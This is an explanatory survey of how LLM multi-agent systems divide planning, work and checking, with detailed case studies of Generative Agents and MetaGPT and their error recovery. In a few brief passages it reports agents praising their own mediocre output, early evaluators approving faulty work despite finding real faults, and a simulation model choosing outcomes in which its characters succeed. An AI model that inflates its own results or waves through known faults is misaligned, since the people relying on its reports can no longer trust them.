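# Planner, Worker and Monitor Roles in LLM Multi-Agent Systems: Flexibility and Error Recovery

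## Planning, doing and checking as separate jobs

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. By itself it cannot search the web, run a calculation or change a file. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with instructions, a memory and usually some tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding software the harness. It assembles the input, runs the tools and manages the memory.

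Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formalize the loop in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. At time *t*, an agent has a history *h(t)*, which at the start contains only the task. The agent selects an action based on that history, the environment returns an observation, and both are added to the history to form *h(t+1)*. The agent's only other information is its instructions and what the model learned in training, so much depends on what each agent's history contains.

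A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that work on a task through messages or shared records. Its builders assign three jobs. A planner decides which steps the task needs, in what order, and who does them. A worker carries out a step. A monitor checks plans, progress or results. Published systems also call the monitor a verifier, evaluator, judge or observer. One agent can do several of these jobs.

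A single agent can produce a one-page report comparing last year's revenue at three companies by itself. It lists what it needs, finds each company's annual report, copies out the figures, writes the page and rereads it before handing it over. Kim and colleagues count this as a single-agent system even when the agent criticises and revises its own draft, because one model in one sequential loop makes every decision.

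Two agents can divide these jobs in more than one way. An orchestrator (a central agent that plans, assigns steps and reads the results) can send a worker to fetch each figure and then decide whether to accept the result. Or one agent can plan and write the whole page while another checks it against the companies' filings and returns it with objections. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this pairing of writer and checker "generator-verifier" in *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) and counts it among the most deployed patterns.

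With three agents, each job can go to a different one. The planner lists the steps: three look-ups, a conversion to one currency, and a draft. A worker, or several copies of it running at once, carries them out. The monitor, which took no part in the planning or the work, opens the filings and checks the numbers against them.

### Why builders split the work

One reason to divide work among agents is that an agent's history has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and long jobs fill it. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) describes how every file and abandoned line of enquiry stays in the window, slowing replies and raising the cost. A subagent, a helper that an agent starts for one bounded job, reads in its own window and returns only its findings. Subagents can also run in parallel. According to Anthropic's account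 of its Research feature, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, a lead agent starts three to five subagents at a time, each using several tools at once, and this cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%.

Checking is worth separating for a different reason. A reviewer that did not choose a design can criticise it without contradicting its own work, as course slides from UT Austin point out. Anthropic reported the same difficulty in practice in a March 2026 engineering article. Agents asked to grade their own output praised it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also inclined to be generous, because it was also a language model, but making it sceptical through better instructions was far easier than making the generator critical of itself.

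The article describes a system with one agent for each job. The planner expanded a request of a few sentences into a specification, the generator wrote the software, and the evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. When asked for a program for making retro video games, a single agent produced one in which the game did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced one with a playable game, but cost more than twenty times as much. This was a single request, judged by the article's author, who built the system, so it illustrates the benefit but does not measure it. After an upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks that the generator could now handle reliably alone, though it still helped on harder parts of the build.

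A team of agents has coordination overhead, the extra computation that goes into messages and hand-overs. According to Anthropic's 2025 figures, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill use) as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. Kim and colleagues also describe a "coordination tax", the loss that occurs when an agent has to condense its information into a message before another can use it. In the revenue report, a worker might read that one company sold a division in March and pass on only the total. The planner would then compare three numbers with no sign that one of them covers a smaller business than it did a year earlier.

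Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) recommends teams when irrelevant material in the context degrades the work, when parts of the task can run in parallel, or when specialisation helps an agent choose its tools or keep to its task. In other cases, it finds, the drawbacks of coordination typically outweigh the benefits. The company's later advice is mixed. Its article index for autumn 2026 lists guidance on folding subagents back into the main agent to improve quality and save money, and, eighteen days later, an account of 1,000 agents that together reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

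### Three kinds of flexibility

Builders often call a multi-agent system flexible, and the word covers three abilities that need not come together.

A system may choose its team to suit the task. If one of the three companies publishes only in Japanese, for example, the system adds an agent that can read Japanese filings. It may also choose its plan to suit the task, so that a request about revenue leads to three look-ups and a currency conversion, while a request about a merger leads to different steps. Finally, it may re-plan, which means changing the remaining steps, their order or the team after work has begun. If the second company has not yet published its annual report, a system that can re-plan adds up four quarterly statements instead. A system that cannot re-plan continues without that company's figure, or stops.

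*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) reports that existing orchestrators often choose the team and the plan in a single decision, and that orchestrators built this way need retraining when the pool of available workers changes. The paper proposes a system that separates the two decisions. Its planner first splits the task into subtasks using only the request. The planner then receives scores for how well the current pool suits each subtask, without learning which workers are in the pool, and decides how the workers on each subtask should interact. A separate component, the matcher, picks the workers. Developers can therefore add or remove workers without changing the planner.

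A system could choose a good team and a good plan and still follow that plan to the end after the second step had failed. Choosing a team or a plan requires understanding the request well, while changing a plan midway requires reports from the workers and an agent with the authority to act on them. In their classification of the capabilities agents need for digital work, Xu and colleagues group re-planning with verification and recovery, separately from ordinary planning. This grouping makes sense because a planner that receives no report of a failure has no reason to change its plan.

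### Four steps of error recovery

Recovery also involves several separate steps. Suppose one of the three companies reports in euros and the worker copies the figure as if it were in dollars. The system has to detect the error, trace it to the look-up rather than the later arithmetic, correct the figure, and redo whatever depended on it, namely the ranking, the chart, and the opening sentence that names the largest company. If the system stops after correcting the figure, the opening sentence can still name the wrong company even though the table is right.

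Anthropic's two articles on multi-agent design describe failures at several of these points. A verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve nearly anything, so errors go unnoticed. Errors are hard to locate in systems where agents react to one another's announcements, because a single alert can set off a cascade across five agents that only careful logs can reconstruct. Early versions of the evaluator in the software-building system found real faults but decided they were not serious and approved the work without repairs. In other cases, the verifier objects, the generator cannot meet the objection, and the two repeat the exchange until they reach a limit on attempts. Anthropic recommends pairing that limit with a fallback, such as passing the problem to a person.

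Each step in recovering from an error requires something different, so a system that does one step well may still do the next badly. Noticing the error requires evidence from outside the work being checked. Locating it requires a trace, the full record of messages and actions from a run. Repairing it requires a worker that can do better on a second attempt, and redoing the affected work requires a record of which steps used which results. Builders can also limit the damage beforehand. For example, the planner in the software-building system wrote only a general specification, because a wrong technical detail at that stage would have spread into everything built on it.

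### Four questions for any design

Multi-agent systems differ in who plans, who checks and on what evidence, who may change the plan, and when the run ends.

*ODSA* (2026), a problem-solving system in which one model directs fresh calls to itself, separates planning, doing and checking unusually clearly. The orchestrator plans and never attempts the problem. Each worker starts with no memory, receives the problem and one instruction, and returns a candidate solution. A verifier checks candidates using only the problem and the proposed solution. The orchestrator keeps the whole investigation in its history and can change the plan at every turn. It also decides when to stop, and because the run ends when it accepts a candidate, it cannot go back and correct a wrong solution it has accepted.

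The evidence a checker receives affects which errors it can catch. In *SAGE* (2026), an orchestrator breaks up the user's request and sends each piece to a planner that selects tools, a worker that writes the exact tool calls, and an evaluator that compares the result with that piece. If the orchestrator in the revenue example asked for profit by mistake, the worker could return the right profit and the evaluator would have no reason to reject it. The verifier in *ODSA* receives the original problem, so it could at least detect such a mistake.

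Builders tend to neglect deciding when a system should stop. Anthropic describes agents that share a store of notes and keep answering each other's entries, using tokens without getting closer to a result. Without a stopping rule, such as a time limit or a set number of rounds without new findings, such systems run indefinitely or stop arbitrarily when one agent's context window is full.

### Names for the structures, and which are common

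Weber (2026) gives a recent set of definitions in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*. The table adds some other names in use, including those in *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026).

| Structure | Who divides the work | Can the plan change during the run? | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Developers, in advance | No, though it may contain branches | Prompt chaining (a plain sequence of model calls) |
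| Router-worker | A router matches the request to one of several predefined tasks | No; the router picks a worker and hands over | Router-solver |
| Orchestrator-worker | A central agent splits the task and writes the workers' instructions | The definition does not require it | Manager-specialist, orchestrator-subagent |
| Planner-executor | A planner writes a plan; workers carry it out and report back | Yes; the planner revises it until the result is satisfactory | Manager-worker |
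| Reason-and-act loop | One agent, a step at a time | Yes, at every step | ReAct |

These labels are used loosely in practice, and "manager" appears in the names of two different structures. *InconLens* (2026), a study of inconsistent behaviour in agent systems, describes an orchestrator that follows progress and decides whether to continue, revise or stop. By Weber's definitions, that system is a planner-executor. Anthropic calls its Research feature orchestrator-worker, but Weber places it nearer to planner-executor too, because the lead agent can revise its strategy after reading the findings. The fit is imperfect because the subagents evaluate their own results and rewrite their own searches.

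The names also give little information about checking. Weber leaves supervising agents, such as those that screen outputs against safety rules, out of the classification, reasoning that developers can add them to any structure without changing it. Two systems with the same name may therefore recover from errors in entirely different ways.

The founding designs, including Generative Agents, MetaGPT and AutoAgents, date from 2023 and ran on models far weaker than those of late 2026. Their structures are still in use, although their scores are outdated.

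Weber reports that orchestrator-worker and router-worker were the most common structures in published case studies of multi-agent systems on one development platform in 2025. The coding agents of four major providers share another structure, a reason-and-act loop that delegates to subagents. Anthropic advises most builders to start with an orchestrator and subagents. All of this concerns systems whose builders had already decided to let a model direct at least part of the work.

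People still do much of the planning and checking for deployed agents in general. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use for *Measuring Agents in Production*. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of steps in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the coverage, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each step but cannot change the order. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied on people to check the output. Half used a language model as a judge, and every interviewed team that did so also used human review, typically by sending the judge's low-confidence cases to an expert.

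The teams answered between April and November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Pan and colleagues present the figures as evidence of how teams approach the problem, and warn against reading them as fixed rates. The teams gave control and reliability as their reasons. Only one of the 20 let its agent explore without a set workflow, and that team ran the agent in a sandbox and used automated tests to check everything it produced.

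## Generative Agents, in which each agent plans for itself

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a language model can produce characters whose behaviour stays believable over days, not just in a single moment. Its 25 characters, each an agent, live in Smallville, a simulated town with a café, a college and a pharmacy. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each character, giving an occupation and some relationships, and the agents generated everything else. All the agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a version of the model then behind ChatGPT.

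Each of the town's 25 agents makes and carries out its own plan, so each is both planner and worker, and the town has no orchestrator. Generative Agents notes that saying an agent goes somewhere or does something is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency.

### What an agent remembers

Every agent has a memory stream, a list of plain English sentences that record what it has perceived and done. A typical entry is "The refrigerator is empty". The game server sends an agent information only about things within its visual range, so agents in different buildings accumulate different streams.

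The stream soon grows too long for the model's context window, and a summary of everything in it produced vague answers. The system therefore picks out entries for each decision, using three scores. Recency falls by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the system last retrieved the entry, so an entry left alone for a day keeps about 89% of its value. Importance comes from the model, which rates each new entry from 1 (mundane) to 10. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush out on a date got 8. For relevance, the system converts the entry and the current situation into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measures how similar the two are. It then rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up:

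score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

All three weights α are 1 in Smallville. The highest-scoring entries that fit go into the model's prompt.

An agent can infer little from raw observations alone. When a user asked Klaus, a student agent, which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, Klaus had only observations to draw on and chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. Generative Agents therefore adds reflection, which runs whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. This happened two or three times a day. The model reads the latest 100 entries in the agent's memory stream and writes three questions about them. The system retrieves memories for each question, and the model draws conclusions, citing the entries that support them. These conclusions, such as that Klaus is dedicated to his research, go into the stream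 as new entries, and later reflections can build on them. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research.

### From the day plan to an interruption

Each agent starts the day with a plan. Without one, a model that picks a plausible action for each moment has the agent Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch is reasonable at each of those times.

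The model receives the character's description and a summary of the previous day, and writes a plan for the day with five to eight broad items. For Eddy, a music student, one item is to work on a composition from 1:00 to 5:00 pm. The model then splits each item into hour-long blocks, starting with brainstorming at 1:00, and splits those into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes, such as a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. Every entry has a place, a starting time and a duration. The plan is stored in the memory stream, where the agent can retrieve it alongside observations and reflections.

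At each time step, the agent records what it perceives, and the system prompts the model to decide whether the agent should continue with its plan or react. For example, Eddy's father John is home early from the pharmacy at 4:56 pm and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The system searches John's memory twice, once for his relationship with Eddy and once for what Eddy is doing. The model summarizes the results, which are that Eddy is John's son, is writing a piece of music for class, and likes to walk when thinking about music. Given this summary, the time and John's situation, the model outputs a possible reaction, which is to ask Eddy about the composition. The system then discards the rest of John's plan and writes a new one starting at 4:56.

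Because the reaction involves another agent, the system also generates a conversation. Eddy perceives John's opening line as an event, retrieves relevant memories, and decides whether to answer. At this point, only John's plan has changed. If he had an appointment at six, it would remain only if the model wrote it into the new plan, since the design has no separate list of commitments to check the plan against.

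The same loop can recover from simple errors. When a user changed the status of Isabella's stove to "burning" while she was making breakfast, she noticed at the next step, turned it off and made breakfast again. The fault was easy to notice and locate because the environment described it in words and showed it to the agent responsible.

### Who checks, and against what

The only regular check in Smallville is the prompt to continue or react. It contains what the agent has just perceived and the memories retrieved for it, and is used to choose an appropriate reaction, not to assess whether the plan is achieving anything. An agent can rewrite its own plan at any step, but it can influence another agent's plan only by talking to it. Users can also intervene by changing objects or speaking as an agent's "inner voice". The simulation has no defined end state, so it runs until the researchers stop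 it, which in the main test was after two game days.

The set of agents is fixed, but planning is very flexible because every agent writes a new plan each morning and can revise it throughout the day. Simulating two days cost thousands of dollars and took several real days.

No agent in the town holds a plan for the group or compares results with a shared goal. The closest thing to a joint project was a Valentine's Day party. Park and colleagues gave Isabella, who works at the café, the intention to hold one from 5 to 7 pm on 14 February. She invited people she met, and her friend Maria helped decorate and invited Klaus. Of the twelve agents invited, five came. When the other seven were interviewed, three said they had conflicts, including Rajiv, a painter who was busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four expressed interest but had not planned to come that day.

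An orchestrator in charge of the party could have asked the guests for replies and found that four who were interested had not planned to attend. Isabella's agent did not have this job and could not see the other agents' plans.

### What the evaluation measured

News also spread without anyone directing it. At the start, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew about the party. Two days later, 8 of the 25 agents knew about the candidacy and 13 knew about the party. For each agent who said they had heard the news, the researchers found the conversation it came from. The number of pairs who knew of each other rose from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs (0.167) to 222 (0.74). Agents invented an acquaintance in 6 of 453 answers about whom they knew.

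A separate experiment tested the parts of the architecture by interviewing the agents. The questions covered self-knowledge, memory, plans (such as what the agent would be doing at 10 am the next day), reactions and reflections. The researchers generated answers with the full design and with three ablations, and paid crowdworkers to write answers in character as a basic human comparison. Each of 100 evaluators watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked the five sets of answers by believability. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

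| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the bottom two rows. Removing plans after reflections had already been removed lowered the score by 1.24 points, much less than the other removals did. No condition removed only plans.

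All the agents ran for the two simulated days with the full design, and the researchers withheld parts of memory only during the interviews. Park and colleagues chose this method because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare, and they expect it to understate the differences. Because only the interviews varied, the ratings measure how believably an agent talks about its life and are weak evidence on whether planning kept its behaviour coherent during the simulation.

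### Errors that stay in the town

In some interviews, agents failed to retrieve relevant memories. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy but said he had not been following the election closely. Tom did not retrieve the memory of hearing about the party, so he doubted that it was happening, even though he remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella there.

Other agents embellished what they knew. Isabella added that Sam would make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist of the same name, whom the model knew from its training data. Agents also misunderstood how some places were used. Some entered a one-person bathroom while another agent was inside, or walked into shops after closing time. As they learned of more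 locations, some began having lunch at the bar.

The design has no means of correcting these errors. An agent cannot notice that retrieval has left out a memory, because no other component searches the stream. Recency, importance and relevance do not measure truth, so a false remark in conversation can enter the listener's memory and later support a reflection. Reflections cite their sources, which would help a monitor trace a false belief to its origin, but Smallville has no monitor.

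The environment also rarely blocks an agent's actions. When an agent uses an object, the system prompts the language model for the object's new state, so the coffee machine becomes "brewing coffee" once Isabella sets out to make an espresso. An agent can enter a closed shop and perceive nothing that would prompt a new plan. Park and colleagues propose writing a place's rules into its description, for example "one-person bathroom", which leaves the repair to the developers rather than the agents.

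Generative Agents designed Smallville to simulate believable behaviour rather than to solve tasks as a team, so judging it on error recovery tests it outside its aim. People do forget invitations or decide they are too busy, and a town where all twelve guests arrived at five o'clock might well have been less lifelike. Some of the errors, such as agents entering an occupied bathroom, do make the behaviour less believable.

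### Do such agents keep coherent plans?

The 2023 test lasted two game days and used a model that is now very old. Later studies cover longer periods and newer models, but few isolate the effect of the plan.

*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to Smallville's design, compares simulated office workers with real ones. The researchers recorded 43 hours in a shared office and modelled five agents on the five people they had observed most. The agents write a day plan and revise it when interrupted, using an architecture adapted partly from Smallville. The real people switched between activities such as computer work, meals and conversation 26.7 times a day on average. When a language model chose the agents' next activity, they made 10.8 to 15.0 fewer switches a day, depending on how the researchers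 described the person to the model. They also varied less from one day to the next than the people did.

These agents were steadier than the people they imitated. Their plans may or may not be the reason, because Cheng and colleagues did not vary the plans' quality. The sample was also small, with five people from one office.

Repetition becomes a problem when simulations run for weeks. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten people for 60 days with GPT-5.6-luna. Four methods that simply prompted the model to write everyone's actions produced near-duplicates 60.5% to 73.5% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a system that keeps updating each person's goals, plans and knowledge along with a shared world. In a continuation of the simulation, the average person had no active project in 30% of their second-week time slots when the system could not create new goals, compared with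 1% in the full system. However, the simplest prompting method beat the full system on two of the three scores for whether each person's changes followed from their experience. Each method ran only once, and the same model generated and judged the behaviour. The simple methods also lack Smallville's memory and reflection, so their results do not show how Smallville would have performed.

Unlike Smallville, *E2Sim* also has a judge that decides whether each action happens fully, partly or not at all, and it counts a goal as complete only when there is evidence for each of the goal's conditions. *E2Sim* reports that the model tended to choose outcomes in which its characters succeeded, so the system draws at random from several possible outcomes. Without the random draw, the share of actions that did not happen as stated fell from 49% to 19%. An agent that chooses its own results therefore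 meets fewer setbacks and has less reason to re-plan.

Growing memories also cause problems. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) put pairs of agents through 40 consecutive social encounters. When the agents used full transcripts as memory, they became less believable and less successful at their characters' goals with every model tested (all from 2024, including GPT-4o). Short summaries helped, but the agents still did worse than humans in harder scenarios that depended on earlier encounters. In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) argue that a single memory stream dilutes a character's core traits as it grows. Agents that stored those traits separately recalled them better by the fourth step of a simulated election day, though the study measured identity and not plans.

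Reviewing the plan before the day begins can catch some errors. In *GATSim* (2025), a traffic simulation, agents sometimes leave out the journey home or use vehicles inconsistently. The system has them review their plans over several rounds and gives specific feedback when a plan breaks a rule. Through this review, one agent found and corrected an inconsistency in its transport.

Reviewing each agent's plan separately does not ensure that the plans fit together. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) examines cases where honest, competent agents failed to arrange meetings that a single agent with all the information could have scheduled. In *IMPACT*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of simulations like Smallville, where an agent may begin a shared activity before the others have arrived. They simulate a dinner party in ancient Pompeii with ten agents running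 on GPT-5.4. Each agent still has its own plan, but every stage of the plan lists who must be present and what must happen before the agent moves on. If someone is missing, the agent can wait, go and look, or send another agent.

Thirty-seven people compared recordings of this system with recordings of a version in which agents moved on by the clock. On a seven-point scale, they rated the clock-driven agents about 2.0 points lower for dealing with blocked plans and 1.7 lower for keeping the group together. For example, the clock-driven agents began a dance performance without the dancer, while in the full system the host noticed she was missing and sent a servant to fetch her. The ratings again concern believability and come from one scenario, with only two runs of the clock-driven version.

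## MetaGPT, a fixed sequence of specialist roles

MetaGPT, a system for writing software, came out in the same year as Smallville but coordinates its agents in nearly the opposite way. Most of its agents wait for a document from another agent before they begin, whereas Smallville's act whether or not the others are ready.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge et al., 2023) describes a multi-agent system modelled on a software company. Five agents work in a fixed order as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality assurance (QA) engineer. A user types a line such as "Create a snake game" and gets back a program along with its requirements, design and tests. Hong and colleagues presented the work at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations.

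The order of the roles comes from a standard operating procedure (SOP). IBM's *Multi-agent PRD automation with MetaGPT, Ollama and DeepSeek* describes an SOP as detailed step-by-step guidelines for a task or process. A software company's SOP might require written requirements before design starts, and a finished design before anyone writes code. The MetaGPT project page writes the idea as Code = SOP(Team), meaning that a team of language models produces code by following the procedure.

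Hong and colleagues designed MetaGPT in response to earlier systems in which agents simply talked to each other. When one model states something false, the next builds on it, which they call cascading hallucinations. They compare long exchanges between agents to the telephone game, in which a whispered sentence changes as it passes from player to player. They also criticize idle chatter, such as role-playing agents greeting each other and asking about lunch. To address these problems, they replaced conversation with documents in a set format.

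### What each role hands on

| Role | Works from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Product Manager | The user's request | Requirements document, with goals, user stories, a comparison with competing products and a list of requirements |
| Architect | Requirements document | List of files, data structures, interface definitions, and a diagram of how the parts call one another |
| Project Manager | Design | Task list, with each code file as a separate task |
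| Engineer | Tasks, design and requirements | Code |
| QA Engineer | Code | Unit tests, and fixes for the bugs they expose |

An interface definition gives a function's name, inputs and return value. The Engineer writes each file as a separate task, so the files work together only if they all follow the same definitions. A unit test is a short program that runs one part of the software and compares the result with the expected one.

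MetaGPT gives each agent a name, a goal and a set of constraints, and it gives some agents tools. For example, the Product Manager can search the web and the Engineer can run code. Each agent works in a reason-and-act loop, so it chooses its own steps within its turn, but it doesn't choose when its turn comes.

The Architect's document includes a heading for anything unclear. In an example in the paper's appendix, the Architect writes under this heading that the requirement is clear. Hong and colleagues do not say which agent would respond if something were unclear.

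### The message pool and the rule for starting

Agents publish their documents in a shared message pool, where any other agent can read them without asking. Each agent subscribes only to the kinds of message its role needs, which keeps irrelevant documents out of its history. The Architect, for instance, subscribes to the requirements document and can ignore most of what the QA Engineer writes.

*Agent Communication*, documentation from MetaGPT's developer DeepWisdom, explains how this works in software. Every message carries a label naming the action that produced it, such as writing the requirements. Each agent has a list of labels to watch for, and the software that connects the agents, called the environment, delivers the matching messages. AutoAgents, another system from 2023, reuses this environment.

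An agent starts only after it has received every document it depends on. Without this rule, the Engineer could start before the Architect had finished the design. Language models usually produce code when asked, so the Engineer would invent function names and inputs that might not match the design. The rule also makes an orchestrator unnecessary, because each agent starts when its documents arrive. However, the rule only checks that the documents exist, so the Engineer will start even if the design is wrong.

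### Who plans, who checks and when the run ends

Three agents share the planning. The Product Manager decides what the program should do, the Architect decides how to build it, and the Project Manager divides the work into tasks. A snake game and a customer database therefore get different requirements, files and tasks, but the designers set the team and the order of roles in advance. By Weber's definitions, MetaGPT is a fixed workflow, although its agents decide much more than the steps of a simple prompt chain would.

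MetaGPT checks its work mainly at the end. Hong and colleagues write that specialist roles let agents verify intermediate results, but the only check they describe in detail is running the code. No agent is assigned to approve the requirements or the design. The Architect's task is to turn the requirements into a design, though it may notice a contradiction in them while doing so.

No agent can change the order of work, skip a role or add one. According to DeepWisdom's documentation, the environment is idle once no agent has new messages to process, and the documentation's example program stops at that point. The run can therefore end without any agent comparing the finished software with the user's request.

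### The repair loop

The 2023 design has one repair loop, which the Engineer runs. After writing code from the requirements and design, the Engineer writes and runs unit tests for it. If the tests fail, it looks through its stored messages, compares the error with the requirements, the design and the code files, then changes the code and runs the tests again. It moves on to the next task once the tests pass, and ends the loop after three retries if they still fail. Hong and colleagues do not explain what happens to the file in that case.

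MetaGPT added this loop because, in its first versions, a language model reviewing the code missed certain errors. The paper attributes these misses to hallucination but gives no count of them, so it is unclear how common the problem was.

The loop works well for mistakes that lie entirely within the code. If the Engineer misspells a database column name, the program stops with an error message that identifies the line, and the Engineer can correct it. Errors that begin in an earlier document are harder to fix.

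One task in Hong and colleagues' tests is to write a program for managing customer records, which must store each customer's name, birthday, age, sex and phone number. MetaGPT's program got the top score, but suppose the Architect had mistakenly left the birthday out of the inputs to the function for saving a customer.

The Engineer writes the database file from this design, then writes a test for it. If the Engineer bases the test on the design, the test saves four details, reads them back and passes, so the mistake goes unnoticed. If the Engineer bases it on the requirements, the test supplies five details to a function that accepts four, and the program reports an error. The Engineer then compares the error with both documents and can see that the design omits the birthday.

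The Engineer can fix its own file by adding the missing input, and the test will then pass. But the design in the message pool still lists four inputs. When the Engineer starts on the file for the data-entry screen, it reads the same design and may build a form without a birthday field. Its memory includes past debugging, so it might reuse the earlier correction, but no step requires it to. Of the four recovery steps, the loop can detect the error and may locate it, but it repairs only one file, and the system has no procedure for redoing the rest.

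Sending the design back to the Architect would fix the error at its source, but Hong and colleagues describe no route for doing so. In an early version of the source code, the Architect watches for only one kind of message, a newly written requirements document (alexanderwu, 2023, *architect.py*), so a report of a failed test would not start it.

The framework itself allows such a route. In an example from DeepWisdom's documentation, one agent reviews the combined work of two others and sends feedback to the agent that did the subtasks. That agent receives this feedback because its designer subscribed it to the reviewer's messages as well as to new subtasks. A designer could connect the Engineer to the Architect in the same way, but would have to anticipate the need before the run.

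If the Product Manager had left out the birthday, the design would match the requirements and both would be wrong. The requirements document in the paper's example opens by stating the original request, so the Engineer might still notice the omission if it had a reason to check. Tests based on the later parts of the document wouldn't give it one, because they would pass.

Running code provides evidence from outside the model, but the model's output still determines what is tested. In the paper's appendix, for example, the Engineer's file defines a button that opens a window for choosing a colour. The QA Engineer wrote two tests. One checks that the initial colour is black, and the other checks that a colour assigned directly can be read back. Neither test runs the function behind the button, so both could pass even if choosing a colour did not work. The appendix also gives a request for a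 drawing program followed by requirements for a colour meter. It probably combines documents from two projects, so it is not good evidence of how faithfully one document follows from another.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Hong and colleagues left out some roles to test whether each was useful. They scored the resulting programs for executability from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the corrections a person had to make. Each correction involved up to three lines of code, typically to fix something like a failed import or a wrong class name.

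| Roles included | Executability | Human corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, Product Manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Project Manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The full team of four did much better than the Engineer alone and cost about 50% more. But these are averages over only two tasks, so a change of one grade on one program moves the average by half a point. The experiment left out the QA Engineer, so it doesn't show what that role adds. It also didn't test a single agent told to write requirements and a design before coding, so the benefit may come from planning first, from dividing the work among agents, or from both.

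The evidence on running the code comes from more tasks, with 164 short, hand-written programming problems from HumanEval and 427 Python problems from MBPP. Adding the repair loop raised the share solved at the first submission by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval, to 85.9%, and by 5.4 points on MBPP, to 87.7%.

MetaGPT's lead over GPT-4, the OpenAI model it used, depends on the baseline. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 alone scored 67% on HumanEval. When Hong and colleagues ran GPT-4 themselves, it averaged between 72% and 81%, depending on the instructions and how they extracted the code. Without the repair loop, MetaGPT would have scored about 81.7%, almost the same as GPT-4 alone in its best setting. The repair loop, which runs the code, therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain over the best single-model result. HumanEval was perhaps an unfavourable test for a team of specialists,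 since each problem requires only one function and leaves an architect little to design.

To test larger programs, Hong and colleagues built SoftwareDev, a set of 70 tasks, and compared systems on seven of them, including five games. With the repair loop, executability rose only from 3.67 to 3.75, while human corrections fell substantially, from 2.25 to 0.83 per program. However, seven tasks is a small sample. Across all 70 tasks without the loop, executability averaged 3.36, and programs that at least ran needed an average of 0.51 corrections. That is fewer than the seven tasks needed with the loop, so the measured benefit may depend heavily on which programs the average includes.

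The main rival in these tests was ChatDev, another simulated software company, whose agents work through dialogue instead of passing on structured documents. The paper's main table gives these results:

| | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Executability | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Human corrections | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Running time (seconds) | 762 | 541 |
| Tokens | 19,292 | 31,255 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 251.4 |

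MetaGPT used about 60% more tokens than ChatDev and produced more than three times as much code. Hong and colleagues count using fewer tokens per line as higher productivity, but a longer program is not necessarily a better one. The individual task scores in the appendix give slightly different averages, 3.9 for MetaGPT and 2.1 for ChatDev. MetaGPT scored higher on six tasks and tied with ChatDev on the seventh, a program for processing Excel data.

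MetaGPT led consistently, but its own designers ran the comparison, and it covered only seven programs. Independent researchers later counted both systems' failures. The two systems differ in more than their order of work, since MetaGPT also has structured documents, different roles and a loop that runs the code. MetaGPT scored 3.67 for executability even without the loop, which suggests that the loop was not the main reason for its lead on that measure. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the fixed order from that of the documents.

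The same procedure also gave very different results with different models, and the documents did not make up for a model that could not write the code. On five SoftwareDev tasks, MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with Deepseek Coder 33B, an open model for programming.

### Fixed order, for and against

The best argument for a fixed order is that it limits how far agents can drift from the task. An agent asked for a list of files or a set of interface definitions is less able to stray than one asked to discuss a project. Hong and colleagues argue that vague tasks encourage hallucination and that narrow ones, such as analysing requirements, guide the model's reasoning.

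Clear hand-overs also help people find errors. In the customer-records example, a person could compare the requirements with the design and see where the birthday was left out. Finding the omission in a long conversation between agents would take more work. Predictability also matters to the builders of deployed systems, and most of those Pan and colleagues interviewed had fixed the sequence of steps too.

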